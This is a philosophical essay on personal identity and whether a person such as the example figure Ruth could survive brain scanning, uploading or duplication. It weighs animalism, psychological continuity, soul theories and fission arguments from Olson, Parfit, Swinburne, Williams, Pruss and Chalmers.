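If a sculptor squashes a clay statue, the lump of clay survives and the statue doesn't. Some philosophers conclude that the statue and the lump were two things made of the same matter, and say that the lump *constituted* the statue. Lynne Rudder Baker and Sydney Shoemaker think an organism constitutes a person in much the same way. Francescotti (2005), in *Fetuses, Corpses and the Psychological Approach to Personal Identity*, describes Baker's example of a woman whose organic parts surgeons gradually replace with inorganic ones, leaving her able to think and act as before. Baker holds that the person would survive this and the organism would not, so they cannot be the same thing. An animalist will deny that the woman survives, so the example can persuade only those who already lean towards Baker's view.

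Constitution theorists have to account for the human animal that sits where the person sits, and Shoemaker does so by denying that it thinks. He argues that mental states have characteristic effects. An intention to finish a book, for example, tends to make the person who has it sit down later and write. Shoemaker infers from these causal roles that only something that persists by psychological continuity can have mental states. He concludes that organisms have none, because they do not persist in that way. He accepts the same conclusion about canine organisms, and holds that a dog would go wherever its brain went. Olson objects that human organisms would then be what philosophers call zombies, physically identical to conscious beings but without consciousness.

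Harold Noonan is a neo-Lockean, meaning that he follows Locke in tying a person's persistence to psychology, but in *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* he also rejects Shoemaker's reply. Ruth and the animal have been made of the same matter for decades. If she now thinks that it is raining and the animal does not, the difference would have to come from the distant past, when only the animal existed, or from some future or merely possible event that would separate them. Noonan finds this implausible. He accepts that two beings are thinking in the chair, and finds this no worse than a statue and its lump of clay having the same weight.

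To explain how Ruth knows which being she is, Noonan proposes that "I" refers only to beings that persist by psychological continuity. When the animal thinks "I am a person", its thought is about Ruth and is true, so neither of them is mistaken. The animal can refer to itself as "the animal" but not as "I", however intelligent it is. Noonan explains that persisting by psychological continuity means having a certain kind of history, which present intelligence cannot guarantee.

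I find no contradiction in this, but it makes being a person less important than we thought. As Olson points out, the animal would be rational and self-conscious and still not be a person, so personhood would no longer mark any psychological or moral difference. In *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, Brueckner and Buford object that the argument for animalism depends on an implausible premise about knowledge. If they are right, Ruth might know that she isn't the animal even though it shares her thoughts, but there would still be two thinkers.

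In a 2012 paper, Parfit tried to avoid the duplication by arguing that the person is only the part of the human animal that thinks. He thought the whole animal is too big to think in the way a person does, because it includes parts that thinking doesn't require. Noonan objects that the same problem arises for the brain. Parfit did not want to say that Ruth is her brain, because a brain can exist without any mental life. That leaves a person and a brain of the same size in the same place, and Parfit must explain why the brain doesn't also think. Saying that Ruth is her brain avoids this problem, but implies that she could exist without any mental life.

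### The brain transplant

In Shoemaker's best-known case, surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's skull. The patient who wakes up, called Brownson, has Robinson's body and Brown's memories and character. Most philosophers find it hard to deny that Brownson is Brown.

Animalists have to deny that Brownson is Brown, because no animal has moved. A detached cerebrum, the upper part of the brain largely responsible for thought, is no more an organism than a detached liver is. If the surgeons move only the cerebrum and leave the lower brain intact, the animal that has lost it may even stay alive. According to animalists, that animal is Brown, and Brownson is Robinson with a new organ.

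Olson tries to explain why we are drawn to the answer that the person goes with the brain. In real life, anyone psychologically continuous with Brown is the same animal as Brown, so we have come to treat psychological continuity as conclusive evidence of identity. Noonan replies that the same is true of fingerprints, yet when an imagined case separates fingerprints from psychology, nobody is tempted to identify the person by the fingerprints. Something else must therefore explain why we think the person goes with the brain.

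Olson's other explanation is that Brownson has what Brown cares about in survival, and we mistake this for identity. This explanation relies on Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters. Noonan and *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* question whether animalists can use that claim, because Parfit's argument for it depends on a disputed account of what happens when one person divides into two.

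Paul Snowdon, another animalist, offers a different operation for comparison. Ruth has a brain tumour that will kill her unless surgeons replace her brain with a donated one, which would destroy all her memories and plans. Snowdon asks whether it is obvious that she could not survive this, even with such a terrible loss. If it isn't, then it isn't obvious that the patient would be the donor either, even if the new brain carried the donor's memories. Snowdon claims only that the animalist's answer is not obviously false, and he may be right about that.

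Animalists have more difficulty with the time when the brain is outside both skulls. If surgeons kept Brown's brain alive in a vat and stimulated it properly, it would presumably support a conscious person. That person would not be an animal, so animalists cannot say that he is Brown. Either the surgeons created a new person by removing the flesh around a brain, or something other than the animal was already thinking in Brown's head, which brings back the problem of the extra thinker.

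Olson responds that his opponents have the same problem, since they must explain why a brain can constitute a thinker in a vat but not in a head. Noonan has a good answer. When a cat called Tibbles loses his tail, he comes to have the same size and matter as the part of him that excluded the tail, but no new cat comes into existence. Likewise, when Brown loses everything but his brain, no new thinker comes into existence.

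Some philosophers, called "new animalists", similarly say that the *organism* shrinks to the size of a brain and then acquires a new body. On this view, Brown moves with his brain, but new animalists have to count a brain in a vat as an organism.

The brain transplant case is a serious objection to animalism, but it gives little support to the view that a person could survive by being copied. Brown's own brain goes into Robinson's head, so people who think that we are brains agree with psychological theorists that the resulting person, Brownson, is Brown. The two groups can disagree about a copy only when it doesn't have the original brain.

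### The embryo and the vegetative state

Animalists do better with the beginning and end of life. When parents see an ultrasound picture of a twelve-week-old foetus, they naturally think they are looking at someone who will learn to talk and go to school. But the foetus has no mental life that could continue in the later child. If psychological continuity is necessary for Ruth's existence, she was never a foetus. Animalists can say she was one, since the same organism has been alive throughout. If she is a brain, she presumably began when her brain did.

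Baker offers psychological theorists a way to accept that Ruth was once a foetus. A wife must be married, but it doesn't follow that a woman who is now a wife has always been married. Similarly, a person must have mental features, but Ruth might have existed before she had any, when she was not yet a person. Francescotti develops this into a version of the psychological approach on which being the same *person* requires psychological continuity, but being the same animal does not. Olson and Mackie object that most psychological theorists make a stronger claim, that Ruth would cease to exist altogether if she lost her psychology for good. Baker herself doesn't think that she was ever a foetus, because she distinguishes the person from the animal.

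Francescotti's compromise won't help anyone who hopes to survive as a machine. He allows that Ruth may be identical with the animal. If she is, she was once a foetus, but she also remains that animal when technicians scan its brain. The psychological condition he adds is only a necessary one, so a machine could meet it without being her. To defend survival by copying, a psychological theorist needs to say that Ruth isn't an animal, which reopens the question of whether she was ever a foetus.

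Suppose that an accident permanently destroys Ruth's mental capacities but leaves her breathing without help. According to the psychological criterion, Ruth no longer exists and the organism in the hospital bed is something else, whereas animalism holds that the organism is Ruth. If she is her brain, she still exists as long as enough of it is left. Olson observes that relatives may decide that such a life no longer has any value, or that the patient has ceased to exist *as a person*, but they don't ordinarily think that the patient is numerically different from the one they loved. This is some evidence for animalism, although the relatives may not have considered the question.

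### Why information might not be enough

Olson's main argument against uploading, in his paper on transhumanism, does not require us to be animals. Applied to copying, it has three premises:

1. We are material things, made up entirely of matter.
2. A material thing cannot persist through complete material discontinuity.
3. Copying transfers only information, so the resulting machine has none of the original's matter.
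4. Therefore, copying cannot move us into a machine.

Olson allows that a material thing can change all its matter over time, as humans nearly do by eating and breathing, but he denies that it can do so all at once. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, only a description from which someone might make another one.

Olson bases his claim that we are material on how things appear. He argues that we can see and touch each other, which we could not do if we were immaterial. A believer in souls could reply that we see and touch only bodies, and some transhumanists say that a person is a pattern of information. But most opponents of animalism today, including the constitution theorists, agree that we are made of matter.

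The claim about copying seems right, because a radio signal, though physical, does not carry pieces of the brain into the computer. If the technicians used carbon from Ruth's sliced brain in the computer's circuits, the machine would contain some of her matter, but this would surely not improve her prospects of survival. So sharing matter is at most necessary for survival, not sufficient, but Olson's argument requires only that it be necessary.

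Olson thinks that the need for shared matter follows from a deeper principle, that a material thing has to cause itself to continue existing. It may need food or medical care, but outside help can't be the only cause of its survival. A defender of copying could answer that Ruth does contribute, because the state of her brain determines the state of the machine. But the shape of the Rosetta stone also determines the shape of its replica, and the stone does not continue existing as the replica.

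The dispute is mainly about whether a material thing can survive complete material discontinuity. Constitution theorists can say that an organism can't but a person can. If a restorer gives a clay statue a new arm, one lump of clay constitutes the statue before the repair and a different lump constitutes it afterwards. Similarly, perhaps an organism could constitute Ruth until the scan and part of a computer could do so afterwards. Baker and Shoemaker both believe that we can survive without material continuity. Olson answers that they only assert this, without explaining how a thing made entirely of matter could be sent by telegraph. He thinks the claim is no easier to believe if organisms constitute us than if they don't.

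Olson seems to be right about this, and the statue example further weakens his opponents' position. The repaired statue keeps most of its clay. If the restorer had destroyed it and made another of the same shape from new clay, we would call the result a copy. A constitution theorist can say that persons differ from statues because they persist by psychological continuity, but then the case for surviving copying depends entirely on the psychological criterion. But Olson's examples of stones and shoes can't refute that criterion, because stones and shoes have no psychology. His argument shows that a materialist who expects to survive copying must explain how, but it does not prove that no explanation is possible.

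Olson thinks the best defence of uploading appeals to temporal parts, which are like the stages in Perry's account. On this view, Ruth's childhood is a part of her in something like the way her arm is. If any collection of things makes up a further thing, then Ruth until the scan and the machine afterwards together make up a material object. That object "jumps" from a brain to a computer without any material continuity, so Olson's premise is false.

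But there is also an object made up of Ruth until midnight and her neighbour from then on. If Ruth knew that someone was going to shoot her at dawn, the survival of this object would not comfort her. A defender of uploading must therefore explain why the object made up of a human before the upload and a machine afterwards is a *person*. Olson doubts that it is, because he thinks the stages of one person should have a selfish reason to care about each other. If kidnappers copied him and let him choose whom to torture, he would much rather they tortured the copy than the man with his own body. He says he isn't very confident about what this shows.

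### What would happen to Ruth

If Ruth is an organism, destructive copying leaves her where she was and kills her by slicing up her brain. On Olson's view she then ceases to exist, whereas Ayers and Mackie could say that she still exists as a corpse if enough of her structure is left. A more reliable scanner would not help her survive, though it might on the wide reading of the psychological criterion.

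If Ruth is a brain, destructive copying still kills her, because it destroys the brain. But she could survive the loss of the rest of her body. If engineers put her living brain into a robot, the robot would contain Ruth, though most animalists would say it contained only one of her organs.

The other kinds of copying are straightforward on both views. After a non-destructive scan, Ruth is the woman who gets up from the scanner, however many copies the technicians make. A likeness built from her letters is not Ruth, and neither is an independent successor, because neither is the same organism or has the same brain.

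Parfit's later position is less clear about destructive copying. As Noonan quotes it, a future person is Ruth if only that person is psychologically continuous with her and the continuity has its normal cause, which is enough of the same brain. A future person is not Ruth if they have neither unique psychological continuity with her nor enough of her brain. A single destructive copy has the unique continuity but not the brain, so neither condition settles whether it is Ruth.

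Whether a person could survive gradual replacement also remains an open question, because most of the old matter is still there after each step. Olson assumes that no animal could be even partly inorganic. If a surgeon replaces an animal's leg with a metal one, he says, the animal gets smaller and has some metal attached to it. On this view, Ruth would get a little smaller each time an artificial neuron replaced one of her own. Someone who thinks that an artificial neuron can become part of a living brain will say that she loses only the old cell.

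## Souls and further facts

Psychological and physical theories give different answers about whether Ruth would survive a scan, but on either kind of theory, someone who had the right theory and knew everything about her brain, body and mental life would know the answer. Other philosophers think that person might still not know whether the later person was *her*. They hold that identity is a further fact, which the physical and psychological facts don't settle. If they are right, engineers could carry out the same procedure perfectly on two patients, and one might survive while the other did not.

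### Reid's indivisible self

Reid gives an early version of this view in "Of Identity", a chapter of his eighteenth-century essay *Memory*. He thinks identity is too simple to define, though everyone understands the question of whether this is the man they met last year. He also thinks a person has no parts, and writes in a passage quoted by Speaks that "a part of a person is a manifest absurdity". He argues that if a man's arm were part of him, then after an amputation the arm would have a right to part of his estate and owe part of his debts.

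This is a weak argument. A page of a prize-winning novel has no claim to a share of the prize money, and an arm could likewise be part of a person without having a share in his rights.

Reid's claim that personal identity has no degrees has had more influence. A warship may change its masts, planks and timbers until nothing original is left, and we still call it the same ship for convenience. Reid says that questions about the identity of bodies are very often questions about words. Persons are different, in his view, because nobody can be partly the same person and partly someone else, however strong or weak our evidence about who they are. If he is right, Ruth's family could not make a machine Ruth by agreeing to call it by her name.

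### Whether the pain will be hers

The best reason to believe in further facts comes from thinking about future pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Pruss asks what would happen if someone erased all your memories and then tortured the resulting amnesiac. Suppose Ruth learns that this will happen to her. She may have no idea whether she will be the one in agony, but it seems to her that there must be an answer. Whoever feels the pain will be either Ruth or someone else, and it is hard to understand how the pain could be only partly hers. If she were told that the question had no answer, she would hardly know whether to be afraid.

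Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion at Oxford, argues in *I am My Soul* that theories on which identity comes in degrees can't make sense of what a person should expect of her future. In his example, surgeons divide the brain of a woman called Alexandra. They put 70% of it into Alex, who will have a happy life, and the other 30% into Sandra, who will have a miserable one. If each of them is partly Alexandra, he says, then Alexandra should expect a life that is partly happy and partly miserable, but nobody will have a life like that.

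Someone who believes in partial identity doesn't have to accept this inference. Suppose a carpenter uses the legs of an old table in a new table that he paints red, and its top in another that he paints blue. Each new table is partly the old one, but neither is partly red and partly blue. Swinburne thinks persons are very different from tables, and it is true that persons, unlike tables, can anticipate future experiences. But then his argument depends on the conviction Ruth already had, that a future experience must be either wholly hers or not hers at all. Parfit agrees that most of us have this conviction, but he thinks it is false.

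### With a soul and without one

If there is always an answer, something presumably makes it the right one. Swinburne thinks it is the soul, an immaterial thing that interacts with the body. His argument, which he gives in the lecture and more briefly in a post for OUPblog, goes roughly like this:

1. Everything we could discover about Alex's body, brain, memories and character is compatible with her being Alexandra, and also with her not being Alexandra.
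2. Either she is Alexandra or she isn't.
3. A thing's parts, with their properties, arrangement and history, determine which thing it is.
4. Therefore, Alex has a part that is not physical, and this part determines who she is.

Swinburne calls the third premise the principle of the identity of composites. He thinks it makes no sense to suppose that a different car could have stood in the same parking space with all the same parts and the same history. He concludes that having a particular soul is necessary and sufficient for being a particular person. When he says that he weighs ten stone, he means that the body connected to his soul weighs that much.

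The first premise is doubtful. The physical facts may seem to leave open whether Alex is Alexandra only because we don't know which theory of identity is true. An animalist would say that they settle the question, because Alexandra is an animal and the surgeons moved only parts of one of its organs. No experiment could show that the animalist is right, but it doesn't follow that the animalist is wrong.

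After the lecture, an audience member asked whether this merely replaces the problem of what makes someone the same person with that of what makes something the same soul. Swinburne accepted that nothing further explains why a soul is the soul it is. Explanations have to stop somewhere, he said, and some physicists think they stop at particles that are exactly alike yet distinct.

*Anticriterialists* think we need not explain a person's persistence in terms of anything else. As Olson explains their view, physical and psychological continuity are evidence that someone has persisted, but they do not always guarantee it and may not be necessary for it. A later being is Ruth if and only if it is Ruth, but there are no informative conditions it must meet to be her. Olson names Trenton Merricks as the clearest advocate.

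Anticriterialism doesn't require souls. Baker thinks that people are made of the same matter as organisms, yet she calls her account of personal identity a "simple view", the usual name for views that don't analyse identity in terms of continuity. Swinburne objects to doing without souls on the basis of his third premise, which implies that if Ruth had only physical parts, those parts and their history would determine who she was. An anticriterialist who does without souls therefore has to say that persons are an exception to this principle. Such an anticriterialist doesn't have to believe in something that nobody can observe, but the prospect of a scan becomes even more mysterious, because there is no soul that could move to the machine or fail to.

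### The combined spectrum

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues against the belief that there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether a person survives. He imagines a range of operations that he calls the *combined spectrum*. At one end, the surgeons change nothing. At the other, they destroy the patient and use new matter to build a replica of Greta Garbo as she was at thirty. In between, they replace varying proportions of the patient's cells with cells like Garbo's, which also makes the patient's memories and character more like hers.

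Suppose there are 1,001 such operations, numbered from 0 to 1,000, and that operation *n* replaces *n* thousandths of Ruth's cells. Ruth will undergo only one of them. She clearly survives operation 0. She doesn't seem to survive operation 1,000, which leaves none of her matter or psychology. If each operation has a definite result, there must be a first one, operation *k*, that she doesn't survive. Then Ruth survives operation *k* − 1 but not operation *k*, which replaces only another thousandth of her cells. Using smaller steps would reduce the difference to a few cells.

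Nothing could reveal where this border lies. The patients who wake up after operations *k* − 1 and *k* are almost exactly alike, and they give almost the same answers when the surgeons ask who they are. If Ruth survived operation *k* − 1, she would have no better grounds for thinking she had survived than the new person would have after operation *k*.

Parfit changes both cells and psychology because changing only one would let some theorists say that Ruth survived every operation. People who tie identity to the body could say this if the surgeons altered only her psychology, and psychological theorists could say it if the surgeons only replaced her cells with exact duplicates. The combined spectrum removes both kinds of continuity together. Parfit concludes that in the central cases there is no answer to whether the patient is Ruth, and that we could know this while knowing everything that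 had happened.

Believers in further facts can reply that the border exists even though we can't find it. Swinburne can consistently give this reply, even though he rejects theories on which a person survives losing 9% of her brain but not 11%. He thinks such a cut-off would be arbitrary if identity *consisted in* having enough of the brain. He thinks continuity of brain, memory and character only makes it more probable that Ruth has survived. On his view, the border is wherever her soul stops being connected to the patient, and it could be in a different place for someone else.

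He can also deny that a fact must be discoverable. *Swinburne's defense of dualism* (Speaks 2006) discusses the verificationist doctrine that a sentence is true or false only if experience can verify it. Experience could never conclusively verify "All ravens are black", since there might always be another raven, but the sentence still seems to be either true or false.

This shows that a hidden border is possible, but not that it is plausible. It is hard to see why a soul should leave because of a few cells. Perhaps God or an unknown law of nature determines when it leaves, but we have no evidence for either. We can, however, explain why people are convinced that there is always an answer even if there isn't. In ordinary life we never meet anyone from the middle of the spectrum, so we have never faced a case without an answer. Without some independent reason to believe in souls, it seems better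 to give up the conviction than to accept the border.

### Recognising people whose souls we can't see

Perry (1978), in *A Dialogue on Personal Identity and Immortality*, argues against the appeal to souls in a different way. Gretchen Weirob, a philosophy teacher, is dying after a motorcycle accident, and her friend Sam Miller, a chaplain, wants to convince her that it is at least possible for her to survive her death. Miller thinks that she is an immaterial soul. Weirob asks how he knows, if that is so, that she is the woman he had lunch with last week.

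Miller can see that Weirob's body is the same, and he assumes that the same body has the same soul. Weirob offers him a chocolate, and he chooses one with a swirl on top because he has bitten into many of these and found caramel inside. He has no similar evidence for his assumption about souls, because nobody can observe a soul to check whether it stays with the same body.

Miller says that he can recognise Weirob by her argumentative character. She replies that he would recognise the Blue River by its dirty brown water, even though the water is different each time he sees it. Similarly, a series of souls with the same character could pass through her body, each inheriting the memories of the one before. Miller can't rule this out even in his own case. Weirob concludes that if our judgments about who people are were judgments about souls, they would all be groundless. Since they aren't groundless,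 they must be about something else.

One could reply that Weirob confuses what it is to be the same person with how we find out, and that our evidence might identify souls as fingerprints identify people. This reply is incomplete, since we trust fingerprints because we have checked them against people we could identify in other ways. Weirob complains that nobody has ever done this with souls.

Swinburne answers that we are entitled to trust our apparent memories unless we have reason not to. He argues that our other evidence of identity depends on them. Speaks quotes an example with two bodies, A and B. The person in body A on even days seems to remember almost everything done in A on even days and in B on odd days, but remembers nothing done in A on odd days. If this happened to everyone regularly, we would stop treating the same body as a sign of the same person. So if Ruth seems to remember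 yesterday's breakfast, she has some reason to think that she was there, whatever she is.

A new soul with inherited memories would seem to remember the breakfast too. But so would someone who came into existence five minutes ago with false memories, and we don't ordinarily take that possibility seriously. On the second night Perry's chaplain also points out that when Weirob wakes up, she knows who she is before she opens her eyes and sees her body. If her argument against souls were sound, it would seem to show that identity doesn't consist in having the same body either. She answers that she may be assuming, without looking, that her body is the same. A believer in souls can give a similar answer, although Weirob, unlike the believer, could check her assumption by opening her eyes.

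The dialogue therefore doesn't refute the soul view, but it suggests that the view is of little help in judging machines. Miller says a rule that holds on earth may not hold in heaven, just as snow in January is normal where he lives but not in southern California. This allows him to say that a soul might leave its body. But it also means that, even if the same memories reliably go with the same soul in ordinary life, we can't assume they still do after technicians copy them into a computer.

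### Pruss's robot

Pruss is inclined to believe in souls, and he argues that a machine is probably not a person at all. If he is right, a machine can't be Ruth because it can't be anyone. His argument has three premises:

1. There is always an objective answer to whether a person still exists, and to how many persons there are.
2. A robot is nothing more than hardware and software.
3. Facts about hardware and software don't always provide such answers.
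4. Therefore, robots are not persons.

To support the third premise, Pruss asks whether a robot called Robby still exists when someone switches him off. It seems that he does, since a vacuum cleaner still exists when turned off, and so does a person in deep sleep. But if the switch works by pushing out Robby's battery, a crucial part of him, it seems that he doesn't. It would not help to say that his memories are still on a disk. Someone could print them on a strip of paper, erase the disk, and have a trained monkey type them back in later, and Robby surely isn't a strip of paper in the meantime.

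Counting robots is also difficult. Suppose ten computers run the same intelligent program with the same inputs. An eleventh, which isn't intelligent, would correct any of them that deviated from the rest, but none ever does. We could describe this as ten programs or as one very reliable program. If we say that there are ten persons and that the whole system is another, then adding the eleventh computer created a person, even though it never corrected anything.

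These puzzles don't show that there are no answers, because we may have good arguments on both sides and not know which are mistaken. Pruss himself allows that some facts about persons are beyond our knowledge. A reductionist can also reject the first premise and say that in some cases there is no fact about whether a person still exists, or about how many persons there are.

Pruss thinks a more serious problem is that the same questions arise about humans. We can ask whether someone still exists in a coma, or where she goes if surgeons divide her brain. If humans were only molecules and the data encoded in them, he says, these questions wouldn't always have answers either. So his argument is against the view that any person, human or robot, is purely physical. He concludes that humans have souls and that robots could be persons only if they had souls too, which he says "would seem improbable".

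That last step is the only one that distinguishes a robot from a human, and he says very little to support it. Cutter (2025), in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, argues that if humans have souls and we eventually create artificial general intelligence, we should think it at least moderately likely that some AI systems will have souls. In one argument, he compares AI systems to intelligent aliens, whom a dualist would presumably not assume to lack souls just because their bodies were unlike ours. His other argument depends on the conjecture that a physical system gets a soul whenever it is "fit to possess" one, meaning roughly that its structure allows it to function together with a soul.

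A computer may not be fit in this sense. If each state of the machine follows from its program and its inputs, there may be nothing for a soul to do. But some philosophers make the same argument about neurons and the laws of physics, and dualists like Swinburne aren't persuaded. So even if Pruss is right about humans, he hasn't shown that machine persons are impossible.

### Whose soul the machine would have

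Even if a machine could have a soul, it might not have Ruth's. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Soul-Body Dualism and Science* says that substance dualism, the view that the soul is a separate thing from the body, allows a soul to acquire a different body. Swinburne takes a body to be a piece of matter through which someone acts on the world and learns about it, so a robot with cameras and motors could be Ruth's body. But he thinks science could show at most that a being was conscious and so had a soul, not which soul it had. The same laws of nature could have produced someone who talked exactly like him and had the same experiences, but was a different person.

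Cutter's conjecture gives believers in souls a reason to be pessimistic about destructive copying. Suppose technicians scan Ruth without harming her and build a machine that is fit to possess a soul. The machine gets one, and since Ruth still has hers, it must be a new one. Now suppose they build an identical machine but destroy her brain during the scan. Whatever gave the first machine a new soul would presumably do the same for the second. Ruth's soul would be available this time, but we have no reason to think that souls move to machines that resemble their old bodies. A reconstruction from her letters would be no more likely to receive her soul, and neither would an independent successor.

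Swinburne says on OUPblog that under normal conditions the soul goes where the brain goes. If so, the safest plan is to put Ruth's brain in a robot. Gradual replacement is riskier, but it never requires her soul to move to a separate machine. Her soul might stay throughout, or it might leave when the engineers replaced some particular neuron. If a new soul then took over with all her memories, neither the engineers nor the patient would notice.

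## Two successors of one person

A scan of Ruth's brain that can run on one computer can run on two, and if the scan did not harm her, she will still be there too. Bernard Williams argued that the possibility of duplicates shows that nobody can survive without their body. Because of this argument, psychological theorists need their condition that a copy has no rival.

### The two Guy Fawkeses

Williams (1973), in *Problems of the Self*, describes a quiet, church-going man called Charles who wakes up one morning loud, blasphemous and apparently remembering someone else's past. Historians find that all the memories they can check fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, and that the rest are plausible and explain things nobody had been able to explain. One might therefore say that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body.

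But if this could happen to Charles, it could also happen on the same morning to his brother Robert. Let f be Fawkes, and let c and r be Charles and Robert after the change. Let M be the relation that someone has to Fawkes if his character and apparent memories fit Fawkes's life. The argument is then:

1. Suppose that M is enough for identity, so that whoever has M to f is f.
2. Charles has M to f, so c = f.
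3. Robert has M to f, so r = f.
4. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so c = r.
5. But Charles and Robert are two men, so c ≠ r.

The supposition in step 1 must therefore be false. If only one of the brothers were Fawkes, nothing would make it Charles rather than Robert. Williams thinks it would be best to say that both have become *like* Fawkes. He then asks why we should say anything different about Charles if Robert had woken up as himself.

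One could answer that this case differs because there is now only one candidate, and Williams admits that his argument is not a proof. In reply to a critic, he adds that it may be right to punish Charles for the plot if he is Fawkes, but not if he is merely like Fawkes. Two judgments with such different consequences should rest on different grounds, but the memory theory gives the same grounds for both.

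His general principle is that identity is a one-to-one relation, so a criterion of identity can't rely on a relation that several things could have to one thing. Adding an arbitrary rule that excludes all but one of them isn't enough. The critic, Robert Coburn, had imagined a man called George who vanishes, and an exactly similar man who appears a moment later. We could rule out duplicates by requiring the new man to be the first to occupy the place George left, but it is hard to see why the place should matter. The same objection would apply if a clinic declared that the first copy it switched on was the patient.

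Causal theories of memory already exclude Charles, because he has no known causal link to Fawkes, but they don't exclude duplicates. If technicians load one scan of Ruth's brain into two computers, the memories in both come from her brain through the same process.

The course notes *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) point out that a body might also split into two halves that both keep functioning, which would make duplication a problem for everyone, including those who base identity on the body. Williams had already considered a man who splits like an amoeba. He answered that we establish a body's continuity by tracing its history, and a complete history would reveal the split, so we would know that neither of the resulting men was the original. This reply works against a theory based only on what people claim to remember. It doesn't work against a causal theory, because anyone who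 traced a copied memory back through the scanner would discover the second copy too. Duplication is a bigger problem for copying than for bodily continuity mainly because people duplicate files every day and human bodies don't split.

### Divided brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Thomas Nagel's "Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness" discusses experiments on these patients. A researcher flashes a word on one side of the patient's field of view, so that only the opposite hemisphere receives it. If the word "hat" appears on the left, the patient insists that he saw nothing, but his left hand picks out a hat from a collection of hidden objects. If "pencil" appears on the left and "toothbrush" on the right, the two hands search independently. The right hand picks up the pencil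 and discards it while the left hand is searching for it.

According to *Split Brains*, Nagel and Parfit both think that the question of whether such a patient has one mind or two has no answer, because the patient has no countable number of minds. Nagel considers several explanations of the behaviour and, as *Implications of the Split Brain* (2010) recounts, rejects each one that assumes a single unified mind, but he doesn't conclude that there are two. In a passage quoted in *phenomenal disunities in the split brain*, he writes that the idea of "a single person, a single subject of experience and action" is in difficulties. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, notes that this might lead psychological theorists to doubt whether the concept of a person makes sense, since they explain persons in terms of minds.

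Other philosophers interpret the experiments differently. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008), Tim Bayne argues against the claim that the patients' consciousness is divided. He prefers a "switch model", on which consciousness moves between the hemispheres instead of being in both at once. Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that the patient has two minds but is still one person.

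Williams's argument depends on there being two people at the end, so it would be weaker if Nagel's doubts about counting applied to copies. But the patient's hemispheres share a body and much of the lower brain, while two copies in separate computers would have no more contact than twins in different cities.

Parfit's fission case separates the hemispheres completely. Olson's *Personal Identity* builds up to a similar case in stages. Surgeons sometimes remove or disable a whole hemisphere to treat epilepsy, and the patient survives. Psychological theorists think that if surgeons transplanted Ruth's cerebrum, she would go with it. If they are right, she should also survive if surgeons destroyed one hemisphere and transplanted the other. If they instead transplanted both hemispheres, each into a different empty head, the two patients who woke up, Lefty and Righty, would each be psychologically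 continuous with Ruth.

She can't be both of them, for the same reason that Charles and Robert can't both be Fawkes. If the halves were equally good, nothing observable would make her one rather than the other, though someone who believes in souls could say that there is a hidden fact about which one she is. But if she is neither, she didn't survive the operation, even though she would have survived if the surgeons had ruined half of her brain. Parfit accepted that she is neither, and used the case to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival.

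Animalists can avoid the puzzle because they think Ruth is the animal with the empty head, but it is harder to avoid for people who think we are brains.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers uses duplication to construct an argument that a person would not survive *destructive* copying. Suppose technicians copied Dave into a computer yesterday without harming him. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who is in the computer.

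1. In non-destructive copying, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in non-destructive copying, then he is not Dave in destructive copying.
3. Therefore, in destructive copying, DigiDave is not Dave.

BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. Most of us would agree that BioDave keeps the house and the friends, presumably because he is the one who had them before. This supports the first premise. The second premise is plausible if whether DigiDave is Dave depends only on DigiDave, Dave and how they are related. The technicians make DigiDave the same way in both cases, and it would be strange if killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

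Chalmers sets this argument against another, based on gradual replacement, with the opposite conclusion. He thinks the best reply on behalf of destructive copying treats the non-destructive case as fission. Dave would then survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. Chalmers concedes that this makes it hard to say why DigiDave shouldn't have an equal right to the house.

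To compare this reply with others, suppose that technicians scan Ruth harmlessly on Monday. Call the woman who leaves the scanner "the patient", to avoid prejudging whether she is Ruth. At noon on Tuesday the technicians start two copies, A and B, in separate computers. On Wednesday the patient dies in a road accident.

### The non-branching clause

Under the plain form of the non-branching clause, a later being is Ruth only if it is the one being at that time that is psychologically continuous with her. Two beings can't both meet this condition, so the contradiction never arises. Olson's *Personal Identity* also defends the clause against a charge of circularity, on the grounds that we can tell that Lefty and Righty are two people without first knowing who either of them used to be.

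The clause seems unprincipled. Olson asks why a second upload would destroy someone whom the first would otherwise have saved. The second has no effect on the first machine. It would be contradictory for Ruth to be both copies, but Olson doesn't think the laws of logic alone could prevent her from surviving.

The clause also implies that a physically harmless scan could end a person's existence. Ruth might find the scan no worse than an MRI, but once a copy is running, two beings are continuous with her, so neither is Ruth. The woman now in her body is someone new, who falsely remembers living in it for sixty years. Olson adds that, for all he knows, Martians are now scanning his brain and making a copy. If so, he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and neither the man who finished it nor anyone listening would notice. He understandably finds this hard to take seriously.

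In the Monday case, the plain clause isn't even consistent. On Monday evening, only the patient is continuous with the woman who entered the clinic, so the patient is Ruth. On Tuesday afternoon, A and B are also continuous with that woman, so the patient is not Ruth. But the copies inherited nothing from the patient's Monday evening, so on Tuesday afternoon only the patient is continuous with the patient of Monday evening. The clause therefore allows the two to be the same person, even though the patient of Monday evening was Ruth.

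Defenders could say that Ruth's life ends when the copies start, perhaps while she is having lunch. Or they could say that the branching happened at the scan, in which case the woman who went home on Monday was no longer Ruth, because of something the technicians would do the next day.

Olson's *duplication problem* arises even with a single copy. He imagines that the British Wittgenstein Society obtains a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain made shortly before he died in 1951. Its members want a replica to answer their many questions about his work, to spare Wittgenstein himself. The Austrian Wittgenstein Society has the same scan and wants to bring back the man himself to attract foreign visitors. But the two societies couldn't do anything different from each other to get what they want. If loading the scan into a computer brings Wittgenstein back, it seems that nobody could use it to make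 a mere replica. Olson objects that there is surely a difference between a person and a replica of that person.

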